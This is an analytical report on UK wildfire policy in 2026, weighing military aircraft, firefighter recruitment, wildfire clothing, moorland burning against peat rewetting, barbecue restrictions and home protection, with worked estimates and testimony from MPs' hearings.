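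If that test still applies, a fire service can't count on an aircraft in the week it needs one. Cyprus is different because the RAF has a standing task there. EconoTimes reports that the new British capability will be permanently based in the UK, but that doesn't guarantee an aircraft will be available. To guarantee one, ministers would have to give the RAF a similar task at home, with a set number of aircraft available at a set notice from March to September.

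### "For the first time"

RAF helicopters have been available for wildfires in Cyprus for years, so MHCLG's announcement that military planes and helicopters would fight wildfires "for the first time" needs qualifying. In the UK, soldiers helped on Saddleworth Moor in 2018, and the military went to South Wales in 2026, though the EFRA Committee doesn't say what kind of help it gave.

Fighting British fires from the air isn't new either. Civilian helicopters dropped water at Nethy Bridge in July 2026, and some fire services have contracts with private operators. So the claim is fair if it means the RAF will have its own equipment for dropping water or retardant on fires in the UK. The A400M would be the bigger novelty, since Britain has no firefighting planes of its own.

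The government hasn't published a comparison between the cost of using military aircraft and the cost of hiring more helicopters. A hired helicopter carries less than a Chinook, but it can be small enough to fill up from a modest pond, and a contract can require it to be on standby nearby. Natural Resources Wales's contractors were already busy when large fires broke out in 2026. More contracts might have solved that problem for less than a military aircraft costs to run, but they might not have helped if every operator was already flying. Without prices for both, it's hard to say which would have been better value.

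### Do drops stop fires?

In the French tests in 2025, staff from an official research centre laid out a grid of cups on an airfield and measured how much retardant each cup caught when the A400M flew over. This is a sensible way to check the thickness and length of a retardant line. But nothing was burning, so the tests can't show how often such a line would stop a fire in heather or gorse.

For its 2020 study, *Aerial Firefighting Use and Effectiveness*, the US Forest Service sent observers to real fires to record what each drop was for, whether the fire reached it and whether it did its job. The study's main success rate counts only drops that the fire reached and whose result was known. Suppose the fire reaches 60 out of 100 drops, all with known results, and 45 of those do what the commander wanted. The success rate is 75% (45 out of 60), although only 45% of all the drops did their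 job.

A successful drop doesn't necessarily make a fire smaller, either, because its purpose may have been to protect one house or give a crew time to leave. Commanders also send aircraft to the worst fires, so a simple comparison could make aircraft look useless even if they helped. The study of Catalan fires found that air support was among the main influences on containment, but a model built from past records can't completely remove that bias. Wicho says an American study and an Australian one were unfavourable to large planes, while one from the French interior ministry supported them.

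France fought its summer fires with 12 Canadairs, several Dash 8s, helicopters, hired Australian planes and help from other European countries, but more than 220,000 people still had to leave their homes. The fires might have been much worse without the aircraft, but a fleet far larger than any proposed for Britain could not stop them in extreme conditions.

The spread model shows why a dropped line needs ground crews to support it. Suppose an A400M reaches a fire one hour after ignition and lays a perfect 400-metre line across its path, 200 metres ahead. The fire reaches the line 20 minutes later and stops there, but it keeps spreading on either side and starts to go round both ends after another 20 minutes. A plane refilling 90 kilometres away needs 48 minutes between drops, so the second load arrives 8 minutes too late. The first drop holds up the front of the fire for 20 minutes, which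 helps only if crews are there to work along the sides with hoses and beaters.

Embers can also blow across a line, and fire can creep through gaps where tall gorse has sheltered the grass beneath. On peat, the equivalent of 2.5 millimetres of rain wouldn't reach the smouldering layer. A Chinook can put more water on one spot with repeated drops, but crews would still have to dig out the burning peat.

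## Would more firefighters or different land management do more?

More firefighters would help most on days like 13 August, when there were too few crews to meet the requests for help. Different land management could make some moorland fires easier to stop, but it would take years, and the people involved disagree about how to do it. Stopping people from starting fires would probably cost least, although nobody has good figures on how they start them.

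### The case for more crews

The fire service has lost 12,000 firefighters over more than a decade of cuts, according to the Fire Brigades Union's *Firefighters demand action as survey exposes wildfire resilience crisis* (2026), published the day before the government's announcement. The union wants at least 5,000 recruits, which would replace about 42% of those lost.

The 12,000 is the union's own figure, and its announcement doesn't give the exact years or explain how it counts part-time staff. But official figures for England do show a large fall in firefighter numbers, of roughly a fifth between 2010 and the early 2020s. Phil Garrigan, who speaks for the fire chiefs, also told MPs that numbers had fallen significantly over ten years while wildfires increased (Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). *Firefighters not adequately equipped to deal with wildfires*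 (Groves, 2026) reports that Wales has lost around 400. Its subheading says Wales needs all 5,000 recruits, but the union is almost certainly asking for them across the UK.

Garrigan was most worried about on-call firefighters, who have other jobs and cover much of the countryside. Their numbers are getting harder to keep up. An employer may let a firefighter leave work for an afternoon, but crews were on Saddleworth Moor and Winter Hill for six or seven days in 2018. One union member described dreading work on days when most on-call stations had no crew, because a single wildfire could use up the whole county's cover.

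If all 5,000 recruits were full-time and worked in four shifts, about 1,250 would be rostered at any moment, and perhaps 1,000 would be available after leave, sickness and training. At five to an engine, they could crew roughly 200 engines, or about four for each of the UK's 49 services. That would have helped considerably on 13 August, provided the services had the engines.

It would also be expensive. If each recruit cost £60,000 a year in pay, pension and other employment costs, the bill would be £300 million a year, more than four times the £70 million the government named in October. Only part of that should count as wildfire spending, because the same people would attend house fires, floods and road crashes for the rest of the year.

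Rob Gazzard of the Forestry Commission made the best argument for ordinary crews over special equipment. He told MPs that between 97% and 99% of wildfires stay under about a hectare, and that an analysis of fire service records up to 2018 found that these small fires took up a disproportionate share of crews' capacity. Local crews put them out before they grow, and an RAF aircraft would seldom arrive in time to help. Steve Wright, the union's general secretary, made the point more bluntly in September, mocking the idea that more aircraft would have put out house fires in Stourbridge (Jarvis (2026), in *Government must ‘face up to reality’ on climate crisis*).

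Staffing is only one reason services struggle. Andrew RT Davies, a Conservative member of the Welsh Parliament, told the union's representatives that Dorset's fire service had 29 drones while others had none, and asked whether poor local planning was partly to blame. Local planning can't explain a national fall in firefighter numbers, though it might well explain the difference in drone numbers.

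### Clothing made for house fires

The union also surveyed its members about the summer. Of the 2,218 who replied, 69% felt significantly under-equipped for long wildfires and only 8% felt fully equipped. Half thought welfare facilities at wildfires were insufficient, and 71% fully supported recruiting at least 5,000 firefighters.

The survey is better evidence of what crews lacked than of how many firefighters lacked it, because members chose whether to take part and those who had a bad summer had more reason to. In a random sample of this size, the 69% would be accurate to within about two percentage points, but that margin doesn't apply when people choose whether to respond. The respondents also included control room staff, who don't wear firefighting clothing.

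MHCLG agrees with the union that firefighters' current clothing is poorly suited to wildfires. The thick layers that shield them from the heat of a burning room also trap their body heat.

Someone working hard gives off about 500 watts of heat. Suppose the jacket and trousers let only half of it escape. An 80-kilogram body warms by 1°C for every 280 kilojoules it retains, so in an hour its temperature would rise by:

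250 watts × 3,600 seconds / 280,000 joules per °C = about 3.2°C

That would raise a firefighter's body temperature from a normal 37°C to above 40°C, which can be fatal, so crews have to rest long before then. Wildfire clothing is usually a single layer of flame-resistant cloth that lets sweat evaporate. It would be unsafe inside a burning house, so crews at a fire like Stourbridge's would need both kinds of clothing.

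Lighter clothing could also make up for some of the missing staff. If it let crews work for 40 minutes instead of 20 before each 20-minute rest, they would spend 67% of their time working instead of 50%, so the same people would do a third more work.

### What £45 million could buy

The government has not published a price for a set of clothing or for a specialist team, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Clothing all of England's roughly 35,000 firefighters would cost £17.5 million at £500 a set, leaving £27.5 million of the £45 million for teams. At £1,000 a set, £10 million would be left.

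The June funding doesn't show what a team costs either. The EFRA Committee says the £97 million is for a pilot of specialist teams, and Garrigan told MPs that the pilot had six teams. That works out at about £16 million a team, which is almost certainly far too high. Eichler (2026), in *£97m wildfire investment to ease pressure on local fire services*, describes the money as an investment in fire and rescue assets, which suggests that it pays for more than the teams.

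Garrigan hoped for an evaluation of the pilot before services built on it. On 21 October the committee asked the government to publish one, and a day later ministers promised more teams. Ministers may be right that England needs more teams, but an evaluation would show what each one costs and whether the five host services are in the right places.

### Burn the fuel or keep it wet

Moorland managers want to burn more old vegetation in winter so that there is less to feed a wildfire. Natural England and the government prefer to raise the water level in peat so that it can't burn.

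In a controlled burn, people set fire to a strip of heather while the peat beneath is wet. Richard Bailey, a gamekeeper who coordinates the Peak District Moorland Group, told MPs that keepers now use quick, cool fires, which burn the leaves and dead material but leave the moss. The Moorland Association, which represents moorland managers, argues that wildfires burn hotter and go deeper into the peat if this fuel isn't removed.

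The physics supports the claim about heat. Fire scientists measure the intensity of a fire's front as:

I = H × w × r

H is the heat released per kilogram of fuel, w is the weight of fuel burned per square metre and r is the speed of the fire. The table uses assumed values of 18,000 kilojoules per kilogram for H and 10 metres a minute for r.

| | Old heather | Young regrowth |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned per m² | 1.5 kg | 0.3 kg |
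| Intensity, per metre of front | 4,500 kW | 900 kW |
| Approximate flame length | 3.7 m | 1.8 m |

American firefighting guidance puts the limit for crews with hand tools at about 350 kilowatts per metre, and for fire engines and bulldozers at about 1,700. Crews with hoses could therefore fight the fire in young heather from the front, but would have to stay away from the front of the other fire. Burning helps only where the wildfire meets a burned strip, and only until the heather grows back. It also produces the fresh shoots that red grouse eat, which gives estates that sell grouse shooting another reason to burn.

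Rewetting makes the peat itself harder to burn. Workers block drains so that the water table, the level below which the ground is saturated, rises towards the surface. A kilogram of dry peat releases about 20 megajoules when it burns. If it holds 10 kilograms of water, boiling that water off takes about 26 megajoules, more than the peat releases, so the fire goes out. If it holds only one kilogram, boiling the water off takes 2.6 megajoules, and the peat can keep smouldering.

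Sallie Bailey, Natural England's chief scientist, told the committee that rewetting also reduces surface fuel, because heather and purple moor grass dominate where people have drained and burned the bog. On this view, burning removes fuel for a few years but helps flammable plants persist. Richard Bailey has seen the opposite, with seeds germinating in damp moss and vegetation building up where it never used to. Both could be right, either about different moors or about the same moor at different stages of recovery.

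### England's burning rules

In the English uplands, the burning season runs from 1 October to 15 April. Since 2025, burning there on peat more than 30 centimetres deep has required a licence from Defra. The earlier rule applied only to peat deeper than 40 centimetres on protected conservation sites. Sallie Bailey said newer evidence showed that peat can function as a wetland at 30 centimetres. The Future Landscapes Forum told the committee that no published evidence showed 30 centimetres to be a better limit than 40.

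Defra approved two of 24 applications to burn on deep peat in a year, according to ShootingUK's *Wildfire hearing* (2026). That rate is low, but it doesn't show whether the other 22 applications were good. Land managers also complain about the paperwork and delay. A letter that the committee sent to Defra in July drew on 190 submissions, almost 70% of them from individual land managers, ShootingUK reports. Like the union's members, these people chose to respond, so the percentage reflects who felt strongly enough to do so.

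The fire chiefs' view deserves more weight because they don't profit from grouse shooting. In May 2025 the NFCC said that reducing preventative burns might put lives at risk, according to a question in Parallel Parliament's *Controlled Burning* (2026). ShootingUK's *EFRA wildfire report* (2026) says the EFRA Committee has since asked for a review of the rules by spring 2027.

### Where the evidence conflicts

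The Leverhulme Centre for Wildfires, Environment and Society (2026), a British research centre, summarised the evidence for the same committee. It found that several land management methods can make a wildfire less severe locally, but most studies cover single sites. Good comparisons of burning, cutting and grazing under British conditions are missing. Rewetting works better on some moors than others because slopes, soil and drainage differ.

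Both sides of the debate over rewetting peat can cite a fire that seems to support them. An MP described a wildfire in Wales that went out when it reached a properly rewetted bog. Richard Bailey described a 2026 fire at Snake Moor in the Peak District, where peat burned within two yards of plastic dams that workers had installed 13 years earlier. The Snake Moor fire shows that dams don't guarantee protection, but the peat there may have been dry, because a dam can leak and peat can dry out behind it. Researchers would need to measure the water table at many fires, including ones that stopped, to settle whether rewetting works.

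Henrietta Appleton of the Game and Wildlife Conservation Trust told MPs that the water table in a natural blanket bog drops by 20 to 30 centimetres in summer. The plants on top can therefore burn even when most of the peat is safe. She estimated that restoration takes around 50 years and said many southern peatlands might be too warm to function by 2061.

The carbon a fire releases depends mostly on how deep it burns. If vegetation and peat are half carbon, a winter burn that removes 1.2 kilograms of vegetation per square metre releases about 6 tonnes of carbon per hectare. A summer fire that also destroys 10 centimetres of peat, at 100 kilograms of dry matter per cubic metre, releases another 50 tonnes. Heather recovers its lost carbon in a decade or two, but peat forms at about a millimetre a year, so replacing 10 centimetres would take about a century.

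The National Gamekeepers' Organisation is therefore right that a summer wildfire can release more carbon than a winter burn. But on these figures, eight or nine hectares of winter burning release as much carbon as one hectare of deep peat fire, not counting any carbon that regrowth takes back up. Winter burning saves carbon only if it prevents enough deep fires, and nobody seems to know how many it prevents in Britain.

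Studies of how burning affects water also have conflicting results. A University of Leeds team compared five river catchments that were regularly burned with five that weren't, and reported in 2014 that the water table was lower in the burned ones. Critics, including a scientist at the University of York, replied that the two groups of catchments differed in other ways. The York scientist's team has tested burning, mowing and no management side by side on the same moors, a fairer comparison that covers fewer places. Richard Bailey told MPs that government-funded research had found winter burning made the ground significantly wetter without harming long-term carbon stores. Wetter ground is plausible, since tall heather takes up more water than short regrowth, but the finding doesn't rule out damage from decades of burning across a whole valley.

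Defra relied partly on NEER155, a Natural England review of published studies. Sallie Bailey said it followed a method that medical reviewers use and that independent advisers had checked it. Critics object that it concentrated on burning and did not fully assess the alternatives of cutting or doing nothing. Land managers have to choose among all three, so this is a serious gap even if the review's findings are correct. A research council study of burning and wildfire was still under way in November 2025, when ministers said they would consider its results (Parallel Parliament's *Controlled Burning* (2025)).

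The two sides agree more on what to do while a bog recovers. Appleton cited a report that recommended extra ways of reducing fuel during restoration. Natural England had commissioned it after fires on three of its reserves. Sallie Bailey favours cutting. Richard Bailey accepts cutting in some places, but warns that tractors damage soft ground, can't work among rocks and leave cuttings that smoulder. Grazing is another option, and the Leverhulme Centre says native cattle may deal with old, flammable plants better than sheep. A sensible review would compare these methods site by site and allow burned strips where cutting is impossible and a fire would threaten lives or deep peat.

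At an assumed £2,500 a hectare, the £25 million for peat would restore only 10,000 hectares, about a third of the area that had burned across the UK by September 2026. Much of the country's wildfire problem isn't on peat, so neither rewetting nor heather burning would have done much to protect the houses in Stourbridge.

### Fewer fires to begin with

Mary Creagh, an environment minister, said in June that land management could help, but that preventing most wildfires would require changing people's behaviour (Parallel Parliament). It is hard to know which behaviour to change. Gazzard told MPs that investigators can often tell only whether a fire was deliberate or accidental, and that he had no scientific evidence that disposable barbecues, cigarettes or broken glass were the main causes.

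Some evidence supports banning barbecues. Garrigan said investigators had traced particular wildfires to them, and an MP cited data from the New Forest suggesting that a ban there had considerably reduced outdoor fires. Wright, who has 25 years' experience as a firefighter, said bans would not fix the problem. A ban could still prevent some fires without fixing the problem. For example, if barbecues started 10% of the 458 wildfires in July and a ban had stopped half of those, it would have prevented about 23 fires. That would be worthwhile for a measure that costs so little.

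Garrigan would link restrictions to a public danger rating. When the rating reached "very high" or "extreme", councils could restrict barbecues, open fires or even access in the areas at most risk. They could use public space protection orders, which let them ban an activity in a defined place and fine people who ignore the ban. Someone would still have to enforce the restrictions in person. The committee's chair, Alistair Carmichael, said visitors had threatened a farmer who asked them to stop barbecuing on the farm. Sallie Bailey said the Covid-19 pandemic had shown the value of wardens, who can talk to visitors and spot smoke early.

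Warnings have limits too. The Mail on Sunday said on its front page that the August phone alert had sparked chaos (Pickard-Whitehead, 2026, *The BBQ meltdown*), and people might start to ignore national alerts if they are frequent. Garrigan and Emma Howard Boyd, who chairs the National Heat Risk Commission, told MPs that the public should see the daily hazard assessment that emergency planners already receive. Publishing it would be cheap, and a local warning would give people a better reason to change their plans.

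### Protecting the houses

Some fires will start anyway, and homes can be made harder to burn. The UK Community Wildfire Resilience Framework, published in 2024 by a partnership of British and American specialists, suggests how. Wildfire Today lists three North American ideas that it would adapt:

- **Community wildfire protection plans**, in which residents, landowners and the fire service identify local dangers and agree who will deal with them.
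- **Fire safe councils**, local groups that organise the work and teach neighbours about the risk.
- **Building codes** for places where houses meet wild land, covering matters such as materials and the space between buildings.

Britain would need its own version, because California requires many owners to manage vegetation within 100 feet (about 30 metres) of a house, and many British gardens are shorter than that. Gazzard said the homes that burned in 2022 included terraces, and that gates, cars and decking can carry a fire from vegetation to a building. One careful household in a terrace can do little if the fence next door leads to the grass. The whole row and the landowner behind it would have to act together, so a community plan makes more sense than a leaflet for each home.

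The Forestry Commission has a method that could help with this. It divides land into zones according to what a fire would threaten, with little or no cut wood left near buildings, a reduced amount in a buffer around them and normal forestry further away. Surrey Heath council has applied the idea to planning. Existing homes are harder to protect than new ones, because millions are already built and Britain has no wildfire performance standard for buildings. Crews defending homes also need water, and Howard Boyd told MPs that at one of the 2022 fires near London, the water pressure took many hours to reach the level firefighters needed.

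### How the government answers its critics

MHCLG presents the October package as help for crews and prevention as well as new technology. The published funding is consistent with that, since all £70 million is for specialist teams, clothing and peat. The union got part of what it wanted on clothing but no commitment to the 5,000 recruits it sought. At the summit, land managers pressed for support for burning, according to ShootingUK, but the measures already announced didn't include it. The government also didn't specify any funding for protecting existing homes.

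Four days after the summit, MPs on the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee asked Wright and Garrigan whether fire services were ready for wildfires and floods (*State of the Fire and Rescue Services*, 2026). The EFRA Committee had already asked the government to say what it would do before spring 2027 to strengthen on-call and volunteer cover in rural areas. New specialist teams can reinforce that cover, but they can't replace a local crew that reaches a small fire in its first few minutes.

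It is hard to compare the options on value for money because the damage figures are weak. Beeson's *How Practical Moorland Management Can Stop the UK's Wildfire Crisis* puts the cost of the 46,000 hectares that burned in 2025 at more than £460 million. That is almost exactly £10,000 a hectare, which suggests that somebody multiplied the area by a standard rate. Actual costs range from far less than that for a hectare of grass that recovers by June to far more for one with a row of houses on it. If the estimate were right, the £70 million would pay for itself by preventing about 15% of the damage in one such year.
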